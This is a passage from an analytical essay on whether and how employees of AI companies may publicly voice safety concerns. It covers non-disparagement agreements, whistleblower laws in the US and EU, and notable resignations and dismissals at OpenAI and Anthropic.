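These rules would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that if people are already too reluctant to act alone, more conformity will make things worse.

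*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people are usually too reluctant to act alone, because of loyalty, the urge to conform, and punishments ranging from lost promotions to lawsuits. Staff at AI companies face most of these pressures, so the table's second column probably describes them better than the first. A commenter on the post adds that the curse assumes that everyone judges by the common good. If nine insiders keep a document secret partly because they own shares, their silence is weaker evidence that leaking it would be harmful.

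Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that institutions often limit the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong places future AI in all three categories.

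That makes an AI leak riskier, but it makes a company's release of a model riskier too. Armstrong wanted large technology firms to take the curse into account before releasing products that regulators would struggle to withdraw. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. An employee who questions a company's safety claims could help prevent that mistake.

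The curse can also keep a false statement in place. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to vetoes, such as those in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Under Gilbert's theory, each party to a joint commitment has a similar veto over ending it. If ten people share a position that they ought to drop, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly wanting to keep it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will want to keep it and all ten will remain committed.

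### Opinions and irreversible disclosures

If an insider publishes a model's weights or a method for making a weapon, nobody can take them back, even if nine colleagues would have refused to publish them. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible acts, but it also affects reversible ones, because undoing them takes effort and some harm may occur first.

When one insider states an opinion, the others can reply. If one researcher says 25%, nine others can publish their own estimates, and a legislator can average all ten. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, whereas the highest tends to be too high, and more so as the group grows. A leak happens even if only the most enthusiastic insider favours it, so it depends on the highest estimate rather than the average.

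Sharing opinions is also the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest, because an insider considering a leak can't tell that their view is unusual if everyone keeps quiet. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", and another commenter on the forum post recommends thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally. Neither slogan gives colleagues a reason to forbid an employee from saying "personally, I put it at 25%".

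An opinion can still do lasting damage if it reveals a secret, or if nobody has time to answer it. A researcher who announced the 25% figure on the morning of the vote might change the result before any colleague could reply. The legislator in this case asked a week before the vote, so the other seven have time to give their own estimates.

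## Non-disparagement agreements and what the law lets staff say

The eight colleagues in that example promised one another to stay silent briefly about a single forecast. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise in writing never to criticise the company about anything. Such a contract can silence people who never made any joint commitment. The law limits these contracts mainly to protect people who want to talk to the authorities, and does much less for those who want to talk to the public.

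### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (17 May 2024), Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Many technology companies ask departing employees to keep secrets, but Piper found it unusual for a company to threaten pay that employees had already earned.

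The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had left OpenAI that spring after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up 85% or more of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him, so he was risking the money only for the right to express opinions.

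After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't if people declined to sign. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted the next day that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about it.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made it harder to believe Altman had not known about the equity clause. In April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity, and several passages allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity or stop people from selling it. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman may have been telling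 the truth, since executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but somebody at OpenAI knew about the clause because staff were using it.

In two cases Vox reviewed, departing OpenAI employees had seven days to sign the agreement. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another departing employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could usually sell their shares only at occasional sales that it arranged. Someone excluded from these sales might own shares worth millions of dollars and be unable to turn them into cash.

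OpenAI then dropped the clauses from its standard exit papers. It released former staff from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former staff on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo would therefore keep his equity, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

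The exception for mutual promises may have mattered most for senior people, who are more likely to have lawyers and to negotiate. Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, pointed out that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. It compared the problem to secret government orders for customers' data. Some internet companies publish a statement that they have never received such an order, and delete the statement if they do. Similarly, if a former employee never says they are free to criticise OpenAI, that may suggest they are still bound, though plenty of people simply don't want to discuss their contracts.

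### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 1 July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they had filed against the company. A letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes their four allegations. The whistleblowers said that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that staff had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts, because other AI companies might otherwise conclude that they could silence their staff until somebody noticed.

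Five senators wrote to OpenAI on 22 July. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. This apparently included mutual promises, which OpenAI had left in force in May.

The next day another senator, Chuck Grassley (2024), asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many of those requests OpenAI had approved. A low number of requests would have been hard to interpret, since people who need their employer's permission to report the employer may never ask. OpenAI's staff handbook now allowed reports to any government agency, and the letter from Warren's office, dated 8 August, asked whether the handbook or a signed agreement would prevail if the two conflicted.

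### Anthropic and other developers

Similar claims about Anthropic circulated in the summer of 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, replied in July that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. But it had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said that Anthropic had begun removing these terms in June, that people who had signed them could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or from revealing the clause.

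Much less is public about the exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies may have no comparable terms, or they may have terms that former staff can't mention.

### A promise to the company compared with a joint commitment

Gilbert regards a promise as a joint commitment between the person who makes it and the person who receives it, so employees who left OpenAI owed their silence to the company, not to their former colleagues. OpenAI could release hundreds of them from the promise by sending a message, without consulting those colleagues.

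A non-disparagement agreement forbids different things from a joint commitment to the company's position. An employee who prefaces a disagreement with "personally" keeps the joint commitment, but the word doesn't help under a lifelong ban on criticism, because the company objects to the criticism whoever's view it is. A researcher who told a reporter, without saying "personally", that the company's risk estimates were too gloomy would contradict the official position but would hardly be disparaging anyone.

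A joint commitment to the company's position probably lapses for people who leave. On Gilbert's account, background understandings can settle how someone may withdraw, and people usually take jobs on the understanding that they may quit and stop speaking as part of "we". A narrower agreement can outlast the job. If one of the eight colleagues resigned two days before the vote, the other seven could still be relying on it, and a new job would not obviously release the one who left. OpenAI's exit contract mattered most after the employee had left, when expecting any loyalty to the company's view would have been strange.

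### Whether a promise obtained by threatening earned pay binds

Suppose a company offers a departing researcher $50,000, on top of everything it owes, for a promise not to criticise it. The researcher can refuse and be no worse off. Departing OpenAI employees faced a threat instead, because they could lose something they had already earned if they refused.

OpenAI could have replied that the equity had always come with this condition, since the incorporation papers allowed the company to demand a release. But an employer can argue from agreed terms only if staff knew the terms, and Vox reported that they tended to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. Also, requiring leavers to sign a release of legal claims isn't obviously the same as requiring them never to criticise the company.

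Under US contract law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration, and handing over what one already owes normally doesn't count. According to Vox, OpenAI gave only equity that people had already earned in return for their lifelong promise not to disparage the company, so a court might well have refused to enforce it. But a departing employee would have had to risk millions of dollars to test this in court, so the contract could keep people quiet even if it was void.

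Philosophers disagree about whether coerced promises bind morally. Thomas Hobbes thought that a man who promises a thief money to save his life must pay, unless the civil law releases him. Gilbert thinks a promise made at gunpoint creates an obligation but not a moral requirement to keep it. Scanlon's principle about assurance applies only to voluntary assurances, so a sufficiently coercive threat would prevent any obligation from arising. Riedener and Schwind would ask what reason a departing employee had, before promising anything, to protect the company from criticism for the company's sake. Someone who resigned because they thought OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly may have had very little such reason.

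Scanlon's answer seems the most plausible for people who left OpenAI. The company gave up nothing in exchange for their silence, so it has little ground to complain if they speak. Someone who signed might still keep quiet to protect their savings, and it would be harsh to blame them.

The researcher who freely took the extra $50,000 does owe the company something. Danger to the public could outweigh that promise, as it could outweigh the agreement among the eight. In that case, the researcher should probably offer to return the money.

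Even when a company pays departing employees fairly for their silence, that silence can mislead the public, and the payment doesn't compensate the public for this. If a safety researcher leaves and says nothing, people may assume the researcher had no serious complaint. They could correct for this if they knew about the non-disparagement agreement, but OpenAI barred departing staff from mentioning theirs.

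### What the main laws cover

In most of the United States, a private employer can fire someone for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, including an opinion. The First Amendment doesn't protect employees from this because it restrains only the government. Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the following rules create the main exceptions for people at AI companies.

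| | Who is covered | What they may say | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Complaints made together about pay or working conditions | Anyone, within limits |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC |
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier AI developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
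| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and security flaws | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and some colleagues |
| EU whistleblower rules | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer and public authorities, or in some cases the public |

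### Group action and disloyal criticism

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It is the only US law in the table that can protect an appeal to the general public, but the Supreme Court limited that protection in 1953 in a case about the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company.

In 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were negotiating a new contract with its owner. Some of them handed out leaflets complaining that the station had no live local programmes and asking whether the owner thought Charlotte was a second-class city. The leaflets didn't mention the labour dispute. The owner fired ten technicians, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three, saying there was "no more elemental cause for discharge" than disloyalty to one's employer.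 Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that loyalty was too vague a test because many lawful union tactics would seem disloyal between friends.

Employees who publicly criticize their employer's product can lose legal protection even when they mention the labor dispute behind the criticism. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minneapolis wanted paid sick leave, and put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The company fired six of them. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the law did not protect the posters, even though they explained the workers' demand, because they attacked the safety of the company's food. The ruling is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to tell the public that their employer's product is dangerous.

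The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers break federal labor law merely by offering ordinary employees severance agreements that broadly forbid criticism. The ruling didn't extend to supervisors, and the Board often reverses its positions when a new president changes its members.

### Reports to US regulators

Under Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, nobody may impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. One of the complaints about OpenAI concerned the same practice.

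Some safety statements could matter to the SEC. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents that companies file when they sell shares to the public, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful after its own lawyers have advised otherwise. A company that told investors "we believe our methods will keep pace" against the advice of its own safety staff might mislead them in a similar way.

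SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It bars them from preventing or punishing disclosures by certain employees about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This protection covers only employees whose job involves critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovered the same danger might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

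Those employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, which matters more for the keeping-pace sentence. The act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Its protections may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of that month.

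The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a US Senate bill that Grassley introduced with five other senators from both parties. It would forbid employers to punish people for reporting an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting would need only a reasonable belief that the violation or weakness existed. Someone who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not remove the protection for a report to Congress.

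In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want to remove the words about an appropriate response, because an employer accused of retaliation could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that no violation had occurred. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, which would matter to someone in Kokotajlo's position, and to forbid companies from discouraging reports, as the SEC's rule does. As written, the bill does not protect public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

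### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered reports about breaches of its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can go to a public authority without telling their employer first.

Staff covered by the EU rules can also go public if the authority they reported to takes no appropriate action in time, normally three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to think the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If they meet these conditions, they aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, as long as the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. But the rules cover breaches of law, not every serious risk, and a researcher in San Francisco would probably also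 struggle to use them against a US employer.

### What the researcher at 25% can safely say

None of these laws clearly protects a researcher who tells a journalist, "Personally, I doubt our methods will keep pace. I put it at 25%." The researcher has reported no breach of law or specific danger, and has spoken to a journalist rather than a regulator. The company could probably dismiss them for it, unless their contract or its own policies prohibited that.

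Speaking out together might help staff if they connect the forecast to their jobs. Labour law might well protect current staff who jointly demand that their employer stop punishing critics, because they are asking for better working conditions. Staff who jointly announce only that the safety methods will fail are more like the technicians in Charlotte. A researcher who supervises a team may have no protection in either case.

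The researcher's job probably includes assessing serious risks, so reporting to the California attorney general would be safer. But a 75% chance that methods will fall behind, without saying when or how, is not a very specific danger. A report that the company's statement is misleading would depend on what its leaders believed and why. If they honestly and reasonably expected the methods to keep pace, they would not have broken SB 53, but the law would still protect the researcher if he or she had reasonable cause to think they had. If the leaders, like the researcher, privately gave the methods only a 25% chance of keeping pace, the researcher would have a much better case.

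The federal bill would protect some answers to a member of Congress. William Saunders's testimony that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models describes the kind of security weakness the bill covers. His doubt that the company would be ready in time is much less clearly covered, since OpenAI could point to its safety teams and say it was responding. The bill mentions only Congress, so a researcher who gave the same answer to a state legislator would have to rely on other laws.

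An older California law might cover the public statement. The state's labour code forbids employers to control employees' political activities, and in 1979 the state's supreme court held that these include openly supporting a cause, in that case gay rights. A researcher dismissed for writing "I put it at 25%, so please pass this bill" could argue that this was political activity. The company would reply that it dismissed them for damaging its business, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

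Former employees who refused to sign anything when they left have more freedom, because they can no longer be fired and an honest opinion about the future is very unlikely to count as defamation. They must still keep the secrets they promised to keep when they joined. A researcher still at the company would have to resign to get this freedom, and would normally lose any unvested equity.

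## Public departures and dismissals: what was said, what it cost and what changed

Most of the best-known internal critics of AI companies went public only after leaving, though a few spoke out while still employed. Their cases give some idea of what critics lose either way and whether speaking out changes anything, but the losses are much easier to establish than the effects.

### OpenAI in 2024

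Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough. Part of his complaint was that the company hadn't kept a commitment, which is easier to check than a forecast.

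Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Less than two weeks later, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. Altman was one of the four directors on it, so it was a weak check on him. OpenAI also dissolved Leike's team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, that April. By his own account, which Mowshowitz relays, he had written a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its models and secrets from foreign spies. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. He also said that before dismissing him, OpenAI asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

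OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, he took a safety concern to the board, as De George recommends, and it counted against him.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, resigned that October. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading company, nor the world was ready for AGI. But he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, so he wasn't clearly contradicting them. He left partly because the company restricted what he could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint that summer, telling Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers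 could publish about risk. Researchers under such restrictions might leave just to state their views, even if those views don't conflict with the company's.

### The resignations of 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. The two best-known were Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Both departures had little to do with whether safety methods would keep pace with advances in AI.

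Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September was a more direct challenge. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his whole post. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. His account is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had recently said, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which was that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

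Coxon then narrowed the disagreement in an interview. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but was worried that competition would push teams to skip steps later. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen much more of OpenAI.

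In one passage of the post, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements are milder than what they think. This passage comes closer to disclosure than the rest of the post because it reports private conversations, but Coxon did not name or quote anyone.

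Anthropic staff receive no shares until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left two months before that and so gave up all his Anthropic equity. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post was probably not meant to raise its value, since it told more than 100 million people that OpenAI was gambling with their lives.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon and had planned to explain the decision later, but Coxon's post prompted Benton to do so that week. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The company's spokesperson had just described its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. Both could be true, because a company can have stronger safeguards than its competitors and still need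 luck to avoid a severe incident. Benton was about to join METR, the organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

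A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was keeping its models from becoming "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". The company had said in August only that its safety work "must stay ahead", whereas the spokesperson claimed that OpenAI was succeeding. That is very close to the invented company's claim about keeping pace. Robinson, who had spent years writing OpenAI's account of its own safety, evidently didn't believe the spokesperson's claim.

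### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, two days before reports of Robinson's resignation, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Sinkewicz (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that *The Wall Street Journal* had reported an allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

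The three employees OpenAI fired had all been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). So although the company's stated reason concerned disclosure, it also had a possible motive to punish dissent. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

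The three researchers deny wrongdoing, but they describe different events. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives each account:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, aloud but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
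- Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

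In the same letter, they denied telling *The Information* about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he wasn't allowed to. OpenAI could also have enforced a rule on its critics that it doesn't enforce on others. An independent reviewer would have to read the messages, the terms of METR's investigation, and the records of how OpenAI treated similar cases. The three sent their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Any of these bodies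 could ask for such a review and publish only its conclusion to protect the employees' privacy.

This table compares the main cases. The last column gives what came afterwards, whether or not the case caused it.

| | Employed when they spoke publicly? | Company position disputed | Known cost | Company's reply | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | No | None before dismissal | Job | He leaked information | No known change |
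| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | No | That it gave safety enough priority | Job, but soon joined Anthropic | Agreed it had more to do | New safety committee, but OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | No | None clearly | Job | Supported the decision to leave | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | No, resigned the same day | That it puts safety before speed | Job and all Anthropic equity | Has some of the strongest safeguards | Colleagues spoke publicly and chief executives called for a slowdown |
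| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | No | That it can manage its models safely | Job | Safeguards are improving | OpenAI promised more work with outside evaluators |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, and again after dismissal | None clearly | Jobs | They mishandled information | Dispute over the reasons |

Few of these people flatly contradicted an official position. Leike wanted OpenAI to keep its promise about computing power. Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged it to honour its commitments to let outside auditors work inside the company and to keep its models easy to monitor. On Gilbert's theory, colleagues who share those commitments would have no grounds to complain about someone for asking the company to keep them, though they might still complain about how that person asked.

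### What retaliation does to whistleblowers

A handful of cases at two companies is a small basis for estimating what employees lose by speaking out. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in other industries. They randomly sampled 30 from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, in 15 industries, and recorded dozens of facts about each.

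Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the 30 whistleblowers. This is a range because 17 certainly suffered retaliation and the evidence on another three was unclear. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%, made little difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%.

Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside.

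Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% of the 30, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Social pressure was at least as common as either, affecting at least 47%. Beri and Baker recommend banning retaliation and letting people report anonymously. But a ban can't stop colleagues from becoming unfriendly toward someone who reports, and anonymity doesn't always last. Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, and two of those later lost their anonymity.

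The study can't show how much such protections help. Everyone in the sample spoke up despite their fears, and every case succeeded well enough to become famous. The sample leaves out people who kept quiet because they were afraid, so fear probably matters more than it appears to in the figures. To measure the effect of a law, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without it, including people who noticed a problem and said nothing.

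The figures also describe people who reported wrongdoing, most commonly fraud and safety violations. They are a better guide to what might happen to an AI employee who reveals a hidden test result than to one who says "personally, I put it at 25%". Beri and Baker expect AI whistleblowers to face severe consequences because they have lucrative careers to lose and work in a small, close industry. But Leike and Benton both found safety work elsewhere almost immediately. Someone whose skills are in less demand, or whose visa depends on the employer, would have more to fear.

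### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of the choice to leave or stay. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen, but when leaving is very easy, people may leave without complaining first.

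Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first. When the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the parents who would have fought hardest to improve them. The same could happen to a safety team. At the company with 200 safety researchers who give its methods a 60% chance on average, suppose the ten most pessimistic average 15%. If those ten resign, the average among the rest rises only to about 62%, but nobody is left at the company to argue that the chance is below 20%.

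Leaving an organisation is less of an escape when its failures also affect outsiders. Parents who choose a private school still live in a town where the public schools are bad. Hirschman thought members in this position may stay too long because they believe things would get worse without them. They can also resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside. An AI researcher who fears a global catastrophe can't escape it by changing jobs, so the value of leaving depends largely on what they do next.

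Staying to argue can also fail, because once colleagues know what a person will say, they can listen and carry on as before. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A company could treat a known pessimist the same way, and even point to that person as proof that it welcomes debate.

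### Bengio's call to leave

A week after news of the three dismissals, Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that researchers he had trained or influenced should leave. He said he had once played down the dangers of AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to sell. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because it alone would behave well, and he did not expect governments to regulate in time.

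Bengio said he was not judging those who stay, and granted that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in whether staff leave, but LawZero also gave the people he addressed another place to work.

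Benton described former colleagues who stay because they feel that their companies are trapped in a race, where less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. In a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a more resigned attitude among people who accept that the race will happen and try to do "their own work as safely as possible".

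The argument about rivals is stronger for a company than for one researcher. A company that stops may hand its lead to a competitor, but when one researcher leaves, the company hires another. Whether the researcher should leave depends heavily on how good the replacement would be. The researcher at 25% thought the improvement project was worth 2 percentage points on average and the fallback project 1.5. Suppose the company would fund only the improvement project, while an outside institute would fund the fallback project but could find nobody else to do it. If the company couldn't replace the researcher, staying would do more good. But if a replacement could deliver three-quarters of the same benefit, staying would add only half a point, and the researcher should leave.

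This leaves out anything else the researcher does at work. Amanda Askell has described colleagues seeking her views before a launch, which suggests that a trusted insider can sometimes delay one, as no outsider can. But a researcher's safety work might also help the company sell a more dangerous model sooner, as Bengio fears. Insiders may also have too little time to use their influence. Robinson had wondered about staying to fight for bigger changes, but wrote that everyone was "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had the chance to consider any.

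Employees who leave can also intensify the race between AI companies by starting a competitor. Anthropic exists because its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and it became one of the two companies that Coxon accused of racing. People who leave for METR or LawZero avoid that problem, though METR depends on companies to give it access.

Some people have joined AI companies rather than left them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the risks of advanced AI at a charitable funder, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it and said he spoke only for himself. Letting an employer read a draft is a reasonable courtesy, and the employer can spot secrets the writer missed. It would be a problem if the employer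 could also remove opinions.

Staff can speak out without leaving, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did when they supported much of what Coxon said, and many people leave without saying anything. A researcher who can speak freely at work has much less reason to follow Bengio's advice than one who can't.

### Whether Coxon's post slowed anything down

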